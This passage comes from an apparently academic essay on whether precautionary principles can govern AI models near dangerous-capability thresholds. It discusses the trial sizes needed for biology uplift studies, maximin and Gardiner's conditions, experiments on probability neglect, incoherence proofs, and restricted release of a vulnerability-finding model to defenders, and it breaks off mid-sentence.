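| Uplift | Participants needed, 80% standard | Participants needed, 95% standard | Participants for an 80% chance of passing the 95% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 90 | 340 | 770 |
| 1.8 | 1,000 | 3,900 | 8,900 |
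| 1.9 | 4,300 | 16,400 | 37,400 |

The two middle columns apply if the larger trial measures exactly the uplift shown. A developer cannot count on this, because chance will push the estimate above the true value about half the time. The last column gives the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of passing if the uplift shown is the true value.

A trial of 340 people seems feasible, though it would be more than twice the size of the one by Hong and colleagues, which they describe as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. A trial of 16,400 people would be over a hundred times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial. New models appeared even during that trial's eight weeks of laboratory sessions, so by the time the larger trial ended, its results would probably concern models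 that few people still used.

The figures may also be too low. The pooled estimate describes a typical task but comes from only five tasks, and adding participants would not remove whatever uncertainty this adds. Testing more kinds of task might remove it, but would cost more.

A fixed standard of proof therefore doesn't limit how much evidence a developer may need. With the threshold at 2 and the standard at 95%, a regulator could apply the same rule to every model, and the developer of a model with an uplift of 1.9 would still face an impossible task, because 1.9 is so hard to distinguish from 2.

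A safety margin can make this worse. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds conservatively because tests are uncertain and may fail to draw out a model's full abilities. Suppose a regulator therefore lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.5, but also requires the upper bound to fall below it. A model with a measured uplift of 1.4 would then need a trial of about 9,000 people instead of 340. Weak elicitation may justify part of the margin, since the interval doesn't measure it. But if the margin also allows for chance, the regulator has counted that uncertainty twice.

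### Meeting the burden to a stated degree

The usual reply to the charge that the strong principle makes unlimited demands is that the burden of proof doesn't require certainty, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. This is a good answer to critics who equate the strong principle with Blackwelder's version. The developer of a harmless model could, and very probably would, meet a 95% standard with a trial of about 600 people. The reply is weaker for models near the threshold, where even a modest standard can require thousands of participants.

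The reply also works only if the regulator states beforehand how much proof it requires and keeps to that standard. The Wingspread Statement does not prevent a regulator from agreeing to accept 80% confidence, then asking for 95% once the developer reaches 80%. The regulator could also choose a different laboratory task after each favourable result. Legal limits on such demands must come from outside the strong principle.

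Developers could also exploit a loosely stated standard. A model with an uplift of exactly 2 has a 5% chance of passing any one trial at the 95% standard. If its developer is allowed to run ten separate trials and submit only the best, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register every trial in advance and judging the combined results.

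The precaution determines how serious the remaining problem is. If it is a filter on biology requests, a developer whose model has an uplift of 1.9 can accept it instead of paying for further trials. The filter would probably be cheaper than testing 16,400 people, and the public would lose little, since the model is almost as dangerous as one at the threshold. If the precaution is a ban, as in Blackwelder's version, the developer can release the model only by completing a trial that nobody is likely to run.

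## The worst-case principle and the charge of probability neglect

Under the strong principle, developers must prove that their models are safe, which may be impossible near a capability threshold. The worst-case principle doesn't require this proof because it leaves probability out of the decision. Under stated conditions, a regulator following it compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

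Critics argue that maximin is too cautious to follow in general and that its appeal comes from a psychological bias they call probability neglect. They say that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people respond to how bad it is and not to how likely it is.

### Maximin in a payoff table

Suppose a model has a borderline result, and a regulator can release it as is, release it with a filter on biology requests, or withhold it. The values below are invented, with 0 standing for having no model and −1,000 for an epidemic that someone starts with the model's help. The table assumes that the filter always works.

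| Option | Value if the model is below the threshold | Worst value if the model is above it | Worst value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a filter | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Release with a filter | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the regulator chooses the filter because 9 is the highest value in the last column. The regulator only has to rank the outcomes, so the choice would be the same if the epidemic counted as −100 or −1,000,000. The choice would also be the same if the chance that the model is above the threshold were 1%, 13% or 90%.

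If the filter occasionally fails, the worst outcome of releasing the model with a filter becomes the epidemic. Maximin then recommends withholding the model, even if the filter fails only once in a million attempts, because making a disaster less likely doesn't improve an option's ranking unless the disaster is ruled out entirely. If someone could start the same epidemic with another developer's model, all three options have a worst value of −1,000 and maximin ranks them equally.

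The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule's caution with two options. The first yields 7 in a good scenario and 6 in a bad one, and the second yields 15 and 5. Maximin requires the first, which means giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the good scenario has a probability of 99%.

Some defenders of precaution prefer minimax regret, which compares each outcome with the best one available in the same scenario and minimises the largest shortfall. In the Encyclopedia's example, the cautious option can fall short by 8 and the other by 1, so minimax regret favours the other option, which yields 15 or 5. The economists Chisholm and Clarke favour this rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends maximin, replying that taking precautions means avoiding the worst case. Their disagreement matters less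 when the possible disaster is very large. In the example with the unreliable filter, withholding the model risks a regret of 10 and releasing it a regret of 1,000, so both rules favour withholding it.

### Gardiner's four conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting maximin to cases where its caution makes sense. Sunstein (2024) quotes Gardiner's illustration in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely these outcomes are, B seems the obvious choice. Sunstein points out that A might be better if you knew it was almost certain to pay the $100.

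Gardiner took most of his conditions from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would hold in it. Rawls argued that they would reason by maximin, but he regarded the rule as suitable only for special circumstances. Gardiner's version applies when:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate would be extremely unreliable;
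- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The condition about gains prevents the rule from requiring people to give up a great deal for a small increase in safety. It excludes the Encyclopedia's example if an extra 8 matters to the person choosing. But "care relatively little" is vague, and the economist Jonathan Aldred has tried to make it more precise by interpreting it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This makes the condition much easier to meet, since decision-makers could value the gains highly and still refuse to trade them against a disaster.

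Hopster, writing about decisions under climate uncertainty, observes that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on the realism condition. Without it, any imaginable disaster could determine the choice under maximin, including, as Manson argues, disasters that the precaution itself might cause.

However, the realism condition partly undermines the claim that maximin works without probabilities. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. The philosopher David Resnik offers a possible solution by separating plausibility from probability. On his account, a threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, for instance because it is coherent or resembles something that has happened before, even if we think it almost impossible.

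Resnik's distinction doesn't help a regulator decide whether to release a model with an unreliable filter. Filters have failed before, so a failure is plausible in his sense, and maximin still requires withholding the model. To release it, the regulator would have to say that the filter fails too rarely to matter, which is a judgement about probability.

Gardiner supports his principle by showing that it fits cases where people already accept precaution, such as buying insurance and acting on climate change. Insurance is an imperfect example, because insurers know fairly well how often houses burn down. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution, and describes several precautionary practices in navigation that together match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle. That may be true of precaution in general, but a regulator who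 has to treat competing developers alike still needs a rule.

### Catastrophe and ruin

Other writers base precaution more directly on the scale of the possible harm. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols defends a Catastrophic Precautionary Principle for climate policy. It incorporates an earlier idea from climate ethics that once a catastrophe is likely enough to take seriously, people should act against it without waiting for a calculable probability, provided that the burden of prevention isn't excessive. This limit is looser than Gardiner's condition about gains. A filter that made a model noticeably less useful to biologists might violate Gardiner's condition, yet could still be an acceptable burden for preventing an epidemic.

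The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and co-authors argued in 2014 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when the possible harm is ruin, meaning the irreversible destruction of a whole system, such as human extinction. A small risk of ruin becomes a large one if people take it often enough. If each of 100 new models carried an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sunstein quotes the group's warning that a lack of observed harm "does not show absence of hidden risks".

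The argument is a good reason not to judge each model in isolation. But it does not really support maximin, because it depends on probabilities and on the risk staying roughly constant. If each model were half as risky as the one before, starting from 1%, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Most epidemics, though terrible, would also fall short of ruin.

### When nobody can assign a probability

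Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be persuaded to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would want to act on the number.

Sunstein distinguishes pure Knightian uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which people know that a probability lies within some range but not where. A range from 1% to 99% is close to pure uncertainty, while a range from 1.99% to 2% is close to an ordinary known risk.

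Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal those probabilities. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labrador retrievers, but that this doesn't mean anyone knows the real probabilities. He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He also rejects treating every possibility as equally likely, because ignorance gives no more support to equal probabilities than to unequal ones.

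Economists have also objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, while the other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of something just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second, which seems absurd. Sunstein rejects this objection for pure uncertainty, because the example relies on probabilities that the decision-maker doesn't have. He accepts a version of it for bounded uncertainty. If a regulator knows only that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, following maximin no matter what must be given up does show extreme risk aversion.

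Sunstein also discusses the objection that Gardiner's principle is trivial, which he ranks as the weakest of four. People should of course pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, but real precautions usually cost much more. Gardiner argues that climate change meets his conditions because the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein answers that following maximin there would greatly raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty significantly. He argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would likewise sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Defenders of maximin can keep the condition about gains and accept that the principle rarely applies to disputed policies, or they can drop it and explain why regulators should give up things they value highly.

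This dilemma is less severe for AI than Sunstein's wording suggests, because he is writing about eliminating worst cases, and many proposed AI precautions are far more limited. A filter on requests about growing viruses would not take away most of the benefits of a language model. Requiring one would not be trivial either, since developers may resist even cheap safeguards if their competitors don't have them.

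Sunstein thinks the most forceful objection to relying on maximin is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often estimate a probability, or at least a range. For example, they might know that the risk of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, and they can then often compare a precaution's costs and benefits across that range. He adds that cases of pure uncertainty do arise, and that we are living with some of them.

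For these cases Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and what would be lost by following maximin. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Maximin would require banning it, but he thinks a regulator might reasonably accept a $10 million loss for the chance of such a large gain. If the worst outcome were a matter of life and death and the best outcomes were similar, maximin would be much more attractive.

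He also asks what would happen if a society applied maximin to many hazards at once. It might face dozens of possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other extremely bad hazards that are up to 90% likely. If it spent whatever was necessary on even one of the possible catastrophes, it might have nothing left for the hazards that were almost certain. Safety regulators have a similar problem, because money and staff devoted to one speculative AI capability cannot be used on others.

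Despite these criticisms, Sunstein ends by defending strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, where waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If this leads to too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". He therefore disagrees with Gardiner less than it first appears, since both would accept a substantial precaution when the possible loss is enormous, its probability is unknown and taking the precaution means giving up comparatively little.

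### The experiments on probability neglect

Two decades earlier, Sunstein was more suspicious of attention to worst cases. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that intense emotion leads people to focus on a bad outcome and largely ignore its likelihood, and that governments then regulate unlikely dangers because frightened citizens demand it. He considered it less than fully rational to treat a 1% chance of harm as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance.

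His clearest evidence came from an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked some participants to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to state how much they would pay to avoid it. Others considered a possible $20 penalty instead. The stated chance also varied between participants.

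| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The payment to avoid the penalty was 18 times as high at a 99% chance as at a 1% chance, while the payment to avoid the shock was less than one and a half times as high. If people had paid in proportion to the risk, those who would give $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock would have given about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance, rather than the roughly $7 they offered.

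Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that people still respond to probability when outcomes are emotional, but unevenly. They become more sensitive to the difference between no chance and some chance, and between near-certainty and certainty, but less sensitive to differences in between. This could explain why a regulator would react strongly on learning that a model might help someone make a weapon, but hardly care whether the chance is 7% or 13%.

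In his own experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others. Half of the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, and the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194, an increase of 173%. With the gruesome description, it raised the average from $133 to $241, or 81%. Probability seemed to matter less when the description was more emotional, but the difference between the increases was not statistically significant. Even the students who read the plain description paid less than three times as much to avoid ten times the risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people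 handle small probabilities poorly than that emotion causes them to do so.

Other research supports both possibilities. Sunstein cites work by Howard Kunreuther and co-authors, who found that people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. He also cites experiments by Peter Sandman and co-authors comparing nuclear waste, which tends to provoke outrage, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that usually doesn't. People who read about nuclear waste responded the same way to a risk of one in 100,000 as to a risk of one in a million. Outrage had about as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

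Later studies have tested the idea with other outcomes. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, including memory loss, insomnia and fever. The students then chose between drugs with different chances of side effects. They also chose between lotteries that replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount they had stated for it. A student who weighed outcomes by their probabilities should have made the same choice in both versions. On average, the students reversed 46.4% of their choices.

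Students who chose at random would have reversed about half, so this figure alone could reflect carelessness. Pachur and colleagues therefore fitted models of several decision strategies, allowing for guessing. For money, people often weighed losses against probabilities, whereas for emotional outcomes they more often compared the worst outcomes and ignored the probabilities. In another study, participants also paid less attention to probability information when the outcomes were emotional. The evidence doesn't rule out Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation that people use probabilities but distort them.

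Most of these experiments asked about imaginary outcomes, but *Money does not stink* used real ones. Participants gambled with unpleasant odours, which they might then have to smell, and with the amounts of money they would pay to avoid them. They were less sensitive to probabilities when they gambled with odours than with money. Like the work of Pachur and colleagues, this is a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea in a new setting instead of repeating the original shock experiment. Together, these replications make it fairly likely that the effect is real, but none of the experiments tested regulators with time, data and expert advice.

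### Values, realism and the opposite error

The strategy Pachur and colleagues describe for emotional outcomes, comparing only the worst result of each option, is maximin applied to losses. This is the best evidence for the charge that the worst-case principle turns a bias into a policy. But a rule can be sound even if people sometimes follow it for bad reasons. Sunstein acknowledged in 2002 that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to concentrate on the worst case. Gardiner's principle applies only in such situations, when there are no reliable probabilities to neglect.

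Another reply is that what looks like probability neglect is mostly ordinary people's concern for things that experts leave out. People worry more about a risk that is involuntary, hard to control, unfairly distributed or especially dreaded. Sunstein accepts that these concerns are legitimate but doubts that they explain most disagreements between experts and the public.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and co-authors argued in 2006 that fears about risk express cultural values. People who value equality, for example, tend to see industrial hazards as more dangerous than people who value individual enterprise do. Kahan and his co-authors warned that regulators who treat such fears as errors will leave to experts questions that citizens should debate democratically.

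Kahan's group offers a plausible account of why people fear different things, but the account is less convincing for the shock experiment, in which people offered almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as a 99% chance of the same shock. Dread explains why someone would pay a lot to avoid a certain shock, but not why they would pay almost as much to avoid an unlikely one. Similarly, values can justify treating an engineered epidemic as worse than a natural one with the same number of deaths, but they don't make the probability of either irrelevant.

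Defenders of precaution can also point out that people often make the opposite mistake and treat small risks as zero. In one study that Sunstein describes, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Ignoring a tiny risk may be sensible for an individual, but governments deal with whole populations. In Sunstein's example, 200 million people each face a one-in-500,000 risk. If the risk is of death, about 400 of them would be expected to die.

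In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein uses this opposite error as an argument for precaution. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe can be, even when its probability is small. Politicians may also delay without justification, because the costs of precautions come immediately and the benefits may come only in the distant future. Regulators therefore can't determine from psychology whether to be more or less cautious. People may overreact to a vivid story about a terrorist with a chatbot and neglect an abstract estimate of an unfamiliar danger. The remedy in both cases is to use whatever information about probability is available.

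### Applying the worst-case principle to the trial

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial provides some of this information. Its pooled estimate implies that the chance of uplift exceeding the invented threshold of 2 is about 13% for a typical task and 7% for the core sequence. A regulator who ignored these figures and reasoned only from the worst case could be accused of probability neglect.

The figures, however, concern a capability, not an epidemic. For an epidemic to follow, someone would have to want to cause one, obtain the materials, complete the steps that the trial left out and release a virus that spreads. The trial provides no probabilities for any of this. If the 13% is right, the chance of an epidemic that depends on the model being above the threshold is between 0 and 13%. The uncertainty is bounded, but the range includes both negligible and intolerable risks, so Gardiner's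 condition about missing probabilities holds only in part.

A regulator could argue that it holds more fully, because the 13% itself may be unreliable. That figure rests on an assumed bell curve and five proxy tasks, and it doesn't account for weak elicitation. These are real weaknesses, but the regulator could respond by widening the range instead of discarding it.

The conditions that the outcome be unacceptable and the threat realistic are easier to satisfy. An epidemic would be unacceptable on almost any view. The threat is also realistic, since language models greatly improved novices' accuracy on the computer-based biology tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested. It remains uncertain, however, whether that improvement would help novices make a weapon.

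Whether decision-makers care little about the forgone gains depends on the precaution. A filter on dangerous biology requests would inconvenience some legitimate researchers, but most users would hardly notice it. The condition is plausible for such safeguards and for a short delay while a developer installs them. It is implausible for a ban, which would deprive people of everything else the model does, including any help with medicine or education. Gardiner's wording is also open to abuse because it refers to what the decision-makers care about. A regulator indifferent to the interests of developers and users could satisfy the condition for almost any ban, so the gains considered should include those that other people would lose.

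The filter raises a further difficulty because a determined user might get past it. The worst outcome of releasing the model is then still an epidemic, so maximin favours withholding the model. But withholding gives up gains that people value, so Gardiner's conditions don't allow maximin to decide. The regulator can justify the sensible choice, releasing the model with a filter, only by judging that the filter makes an epidemic too unlikely to count as a realistic threat. In practice, the worst-case principle can justify imposing safeguards on this model only if someone estimates how well the safeguards work.

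A regulator can compare worst cases immediately, so the principle doesn't require the developer to run further trials. For the same reason, the developer may have no way to get the precaution lifted. A favourable trial makes a threshold crossing less probable, but under maximin that doesn't change the decision until the threat stops being realistic.

A regulator could solve this problem by setting a de minimis level, a probability below which it will ignore a threat. Suppose the level is a 1% chance that uplift exceeds 2. If the midpoint of the pooled estimate stayed at 1.39 and the uncertainty shrank as before, a trial of about 660 people would bring the chance down to 1%. At a measured uplift of 1.9, the developer would need about 33,000 people, so a de minimis level, like the strong principle's standard of proof, requires a very large trial when uplift is near the threshold.

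A larger trial could also help the developer by making the probabilities more reliable, since maximin applies only when reliable probabilities are missing. A regulator who wants to keep the precaution therefore has a reason to call every new estimate unreliable. Gardiner's conditions include no standard for when an estimate is reliable enough, so the regulator would have to set one before the trial begins.

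## Whether precaution forbids both release and restriction

The worst-case principle favours withholding a model whose filter might fail, but only if withholding it is safe. Critics of precaution point out that restrictions can be dangerous too. A government that keeps a model from attackers may also keep it from the people who protect hospitals and power stations. If precaution rules out every option that might do serious harm, it could rule out both release and restriction, leaving a regulator with no permissible option.

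The paralysis objection is that precaution forbids both release and restriction. Sunstein bases it on the risks that regulation creates, Manson on how little evidence some precautionary principles require, and the philosopher Martin Peterson on a formal proof.

### Sunstein: regulation creates risks of its own

In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein argues that the strongest precautionary principles are incoherent. The version he attacks requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein objects that this version "leads in no direction at all" because regulation carries possible risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and failing to regulate.

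*Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* (Ahteensuu, 2007) recounts one of Sunstein's examples. In 2002 the United States donated thousands of tons of corn to Zambia, whose government refused it because some of the kernels were probably genetically modified. A World Health Organization scenario predicted that at least 35,000 Zambians would starve if the country could not find more corn. Accepting and refusing the corn both carried a possible risk to health.

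The laboratory trial can produce the same deadlock. Under a 95% standard of proof, the developer cannot show that uplift is below the hypothetical threshold, so it may not release the model without precautions. If the regulator must show with equal confidence that restricting the model won't seriously delay work on vaccines, it probably cannot do that either. When both burdens apply, the regulator may neither allow the release nor prevent it.

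A regulator could reply that the Wingspread Statement applies to an "activity", and that only the developer is engaged in one, whereas a restriction leaves the world as it was. Sunstein would answer that the principle then gives guidance only because the regulator is ignoring part of the problem. If a government blocks a vaccine, people die of a disease the vaccine would have prevented, and their deaths are no less harmful because the government only imposed a restriction.

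A more principled argument for treating the two sides differently comes from the philosopher Stephen John. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a government's duty not to harm its population overrides its weaker duty to do good. On this view, regulatory decisions that lead to harm are worse than those that only lose a benefit. This is a reasonable ground for sacrificing some convenience to prevent an epidemic. It helps less when a restriction removes a protection, because people disagree about whether losing the protection is a harm or a lost benefit.

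The Encyclopedia also reports Randall's reply to Sunstein. Randall argues that the objection depends on two hidden assumptions: that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. He denies both, because most precautionary principles apply only to severe dangers and historical cases suggest that the harms on the two sides are typically unequal. He accepts that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat, but sees no reason why a precautionary principle cannot include that condition.

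This is a good defence of most versions, though not of the Wingspread Statement read literally, which covers any threat of harm.

Ahteensuu denies a different premise, that a precautionary principle must assume its own precautions are free of risk. He points out that the Wingspread Statement calls for considering inaction too, and he thinks that "cost-effective" in Principle 15 can cover losses other than money. Where a principle does allow that assumption, he would amend it to rule out precautions that could plausibly impose an unacceptable risk. Steel similarly requires that a rule not forbid the precaution it recommends.

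Ahteensuu's amendment works if at least one precaution is safe enough, and a filter on requests about growing viruses may be. If release and every available restriction each plausibly impose unacceptable risks, the amended principle still rules out every option. Ahteensuu advises considering the risks of release and restriction symmetrically in such conflicts. That is sensible, but the regulator must then compare the risks, and the principle includes no method for doing so.

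### Manson: if mere possibility is enough

Manson's argument concerns the knowledge condition. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises his 2002 paper, which examines a "catastrophe principle". Under this principle, the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe justifies a remedy against it.

Manson compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The usual objection is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of self-interest and rewards those who follow the evidence, so belief might also lead to eternal suffering. Similarly, a regulator might block a model because it could help someone start an epidemic. But a scientist might have used the model to stop an epidemic, so the catastrophe principle also forbids blocking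 it.

The obvious remedy is to require some evidence. The trial suggests a 13% chance that the models exceed the invented threshold, while no comparable evidence supports the story about the scientist. But Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence a principle requires before it counts something as a threat, the less useful it is when the science is uncertain, which is when people want a precautionary principle.

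A precautionary principle can require more than mere possibility without requiring proof, and no major version needs to treat mere possibility as sufficient grounds for precaution. Manson's argument refutes the catastrophe principle but does little to weaken the other versions. It does not address cases where there is good evidence that both release and restriction carry a catastrophic risk.

### Peterson's proof

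Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the principle can reasonably be applied to decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. His argument is against using the principle as a rule for choosing between options, and he allows that it may still guide what people believe. Four years earlier, he had helped Sandin and colleagues defend precaution against other objections.

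"Fatal" here means bad enough to trigger precaution. The more powerful of Peterson's two theorems shows that a decision-maker cannot satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other. The condition doesn't apply if the fatal outcomes are negligibly unlikely.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If a worse non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
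- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- **Total order.** Any two options can be ranked, nobody prefers each of two options to the other, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

A simplified example, with invented figures, shows where the conflict lies.

| Option | Great benefits | Modest benefits | Epidemic |
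|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a filter | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Release with a filter | 30% | 66% | 4% |

The filter makes the model less useful but reduces the chance of an epidemic by one percentage point. Suppose this reduction exactly makes up for the lost benefits, so the options are equally good. If one percentage point is enough to count as "sufficiently more likely", the precaution condition implies that the filter is better, which contradicts the assumption that the options are equally good.

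The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem disputes three of Peterson's assumptions in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* He first denies that decision-makers always have the list of possible outcomes that the theorem requires. Nobody foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, and some writers think precaution matters most in cases like that. Randall similarly replies that Peterson assumes the ideal conditions for ordinary risk management, with known outcomes and at least a rough idea of their relative likelihood. He is not surprised that a principle meant for other conditions does badly there.

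This reply is weak for a borderline capability result, because the regulator knows which outcome it fears and has a rough probability for the capability. The ozone example also supports the other side, because a danger that nobody has thought of cannot trigger a precautionary principle. Ahteensuu cites the lawyer Daniel Bodansky, who observes that chlorofluorocarbons seemed harmless when they were new and that cautious regulators would probably have allowed them, since scientists weren't testing for the right effects.

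Boyer-Kassem's second objection is to the Archimedean condition, under which very bad outcomes can be traded off against large benefits. People who accept precaution in Peterson's sense believe that some outcomes are so bad that even enormous benefits cannot justify risking them. Boyer-Kassem argues that the conflict between the two conditions is unsurprising because they express opposite values.

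His third objection is that Peterson's precaution condition depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines a team that can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. To add illustrative numbers, suppose the first method kills the team in one situation, with a 10% chance, and the second kills it in any of five situations, each with a 4% chance. Under Peterson's condition, the team would compare 10% with 4% and choose the second method. No sensible advocate of precaution would accept that choice, because the second method's total risk is 20%.

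Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintains that he can answer each objection. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives him considerable support by proving a stronger theorem, which drops dominance and total order and replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one. The weaker condition requires only that, for at least one pair of options, it is acceptable to choose the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. This requirement still contradicts the precaution condition.

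Stewart's theorem doesn't require a common scale for lives and money, or even that every pair of options be comparable. One of his examples of a hard comparison is whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or would delay great improvements in millions of lives. His version also avoids the problem in the nuclear example, because it adds together all the situations in which an option leads to its catastrophic outcome.

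Boyer-Kassem's second objection still holds in a narrower form. A defender of precaution who rejects Stewart's condition must refuse every option that is sufficiently more likely than an alternative to end in catastrophe, whatever its benefits. That position is consistent but very demanding, and most advocates of precaution want to allow some trade-offs.

H. Orri Stefánsson shows in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* why it is hard for a precautionary principle to allow trade-offs. To allow them, the principle has to ignore either small differences in catastrophic risk or risks below some level. Otherwise, even the smallest increase in risk would outweigh any benefit.

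Suppose a regulator disregards differences in risk below one percentage point. A developer loosens its filter in 50 steps, each of which makes the model more useful and raises the chance of an epidemic by 0.1 points. The regulator prefers each new version to the one before it. Yet the final version is 5 points riskier than the first, so the regulator also prefers the first version to the final one, which makes its preferences circular.

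Suppose the regulator instead disregards any risk below 1%. It would approve twenty models separately if each carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but it would reject them as a package, because the chance of at least one catastrophe among them is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. To be consistent, it would have to foresee every model it will ever consider.

Stefánsson allows that defenders of precaution might accept this second problem, and a regulator could reduce it by limiting the combined risk of all models. His results don't apply where nobody can compare likelihoods at all, but he thinks we are almost never that ignorant. The proofs show that a regulator who wants both precaution and trade-offs has to limit one of them openly, not that precaution leaves the regulator with no option.

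### Four ways a precaution can create risk

Once a precautionary principle also covers the risks that precautions create, whether a particular restriction makes people safer is largely a question of fact. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener classify these new risks by whether they are the same kind as the old risk and whether they fall on the same people.

| Type | New risk | Who bears it | AI example |
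|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same kind | Same people | Nobody may use a model that finds software flaws, so computer users remain exposed to attacks through flaws that nobody has repaired. |
| Substitution | Different kind | Same people | A biology filter protects the public from engineered viruses but slows research on natural ones. |
| Transfer | Same kind | Different people | Large companies get a defensive model, so attackers turn to small hospitals. |
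| Transformation | Different kind | Different people | A country withholds a model to prevent cyberattacks, and patients elsewhere who have no doctor lose a source of medical advice. |

Offsets are the easiest to assess, because the regulator can compare the number of attacks with and without the restriction. Transfers raise a question of fairness even if the total harm falls. Substitutions and transformations also require a judgement about how bad different harms are. Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread Statement doesn't help with such judgements, since it protects human health and the environment but doesn't rank them for cases where they conflict.

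### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release but gave defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them. Withholding it from everyone would protect against attackers but also deny defenders a tool.

The version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein attacks forbids both general release and complete withholding, because each could lead to serious attacks. It also forbids restricted access, because an attacker might steal the model, someone with legitimate access might misuse it, and organisations outside the programme may become easier targets than those inside.

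Turner and Hartzell distinguish two kinds of precaution: abstaining from an activity and making its harmful effects less likely. Giving access only to defenders is the second kind. A principle that compares risks can favor it over complete withholding if defenders prevent more attacks than leaks and misuse make possible.

The advantage of giving defenders early access depends on when attackers will get a comparable model. If they are likely to get one within months, withholding this model from everybody only postpones the danger, because the flaws will still be there when the other model arrives. Defenders with early access can use that time to repair them. Early access helps less if repairs are slow, since more people then know about flaws that remain open. It also helps less if no comparable model is coming, because withholding this one from everybody would then keep the ability from attackers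 for much longer.

Restrictions may also drive users to a rival model with weaker safeguards. Let d be the share of dangerous users who switch, f the danger of the restricted model and r the danger of the rival, where the unrestricted model has a danger of 1. If the number of dangerous users stays the same, the restriction changes the total danger from 1 to

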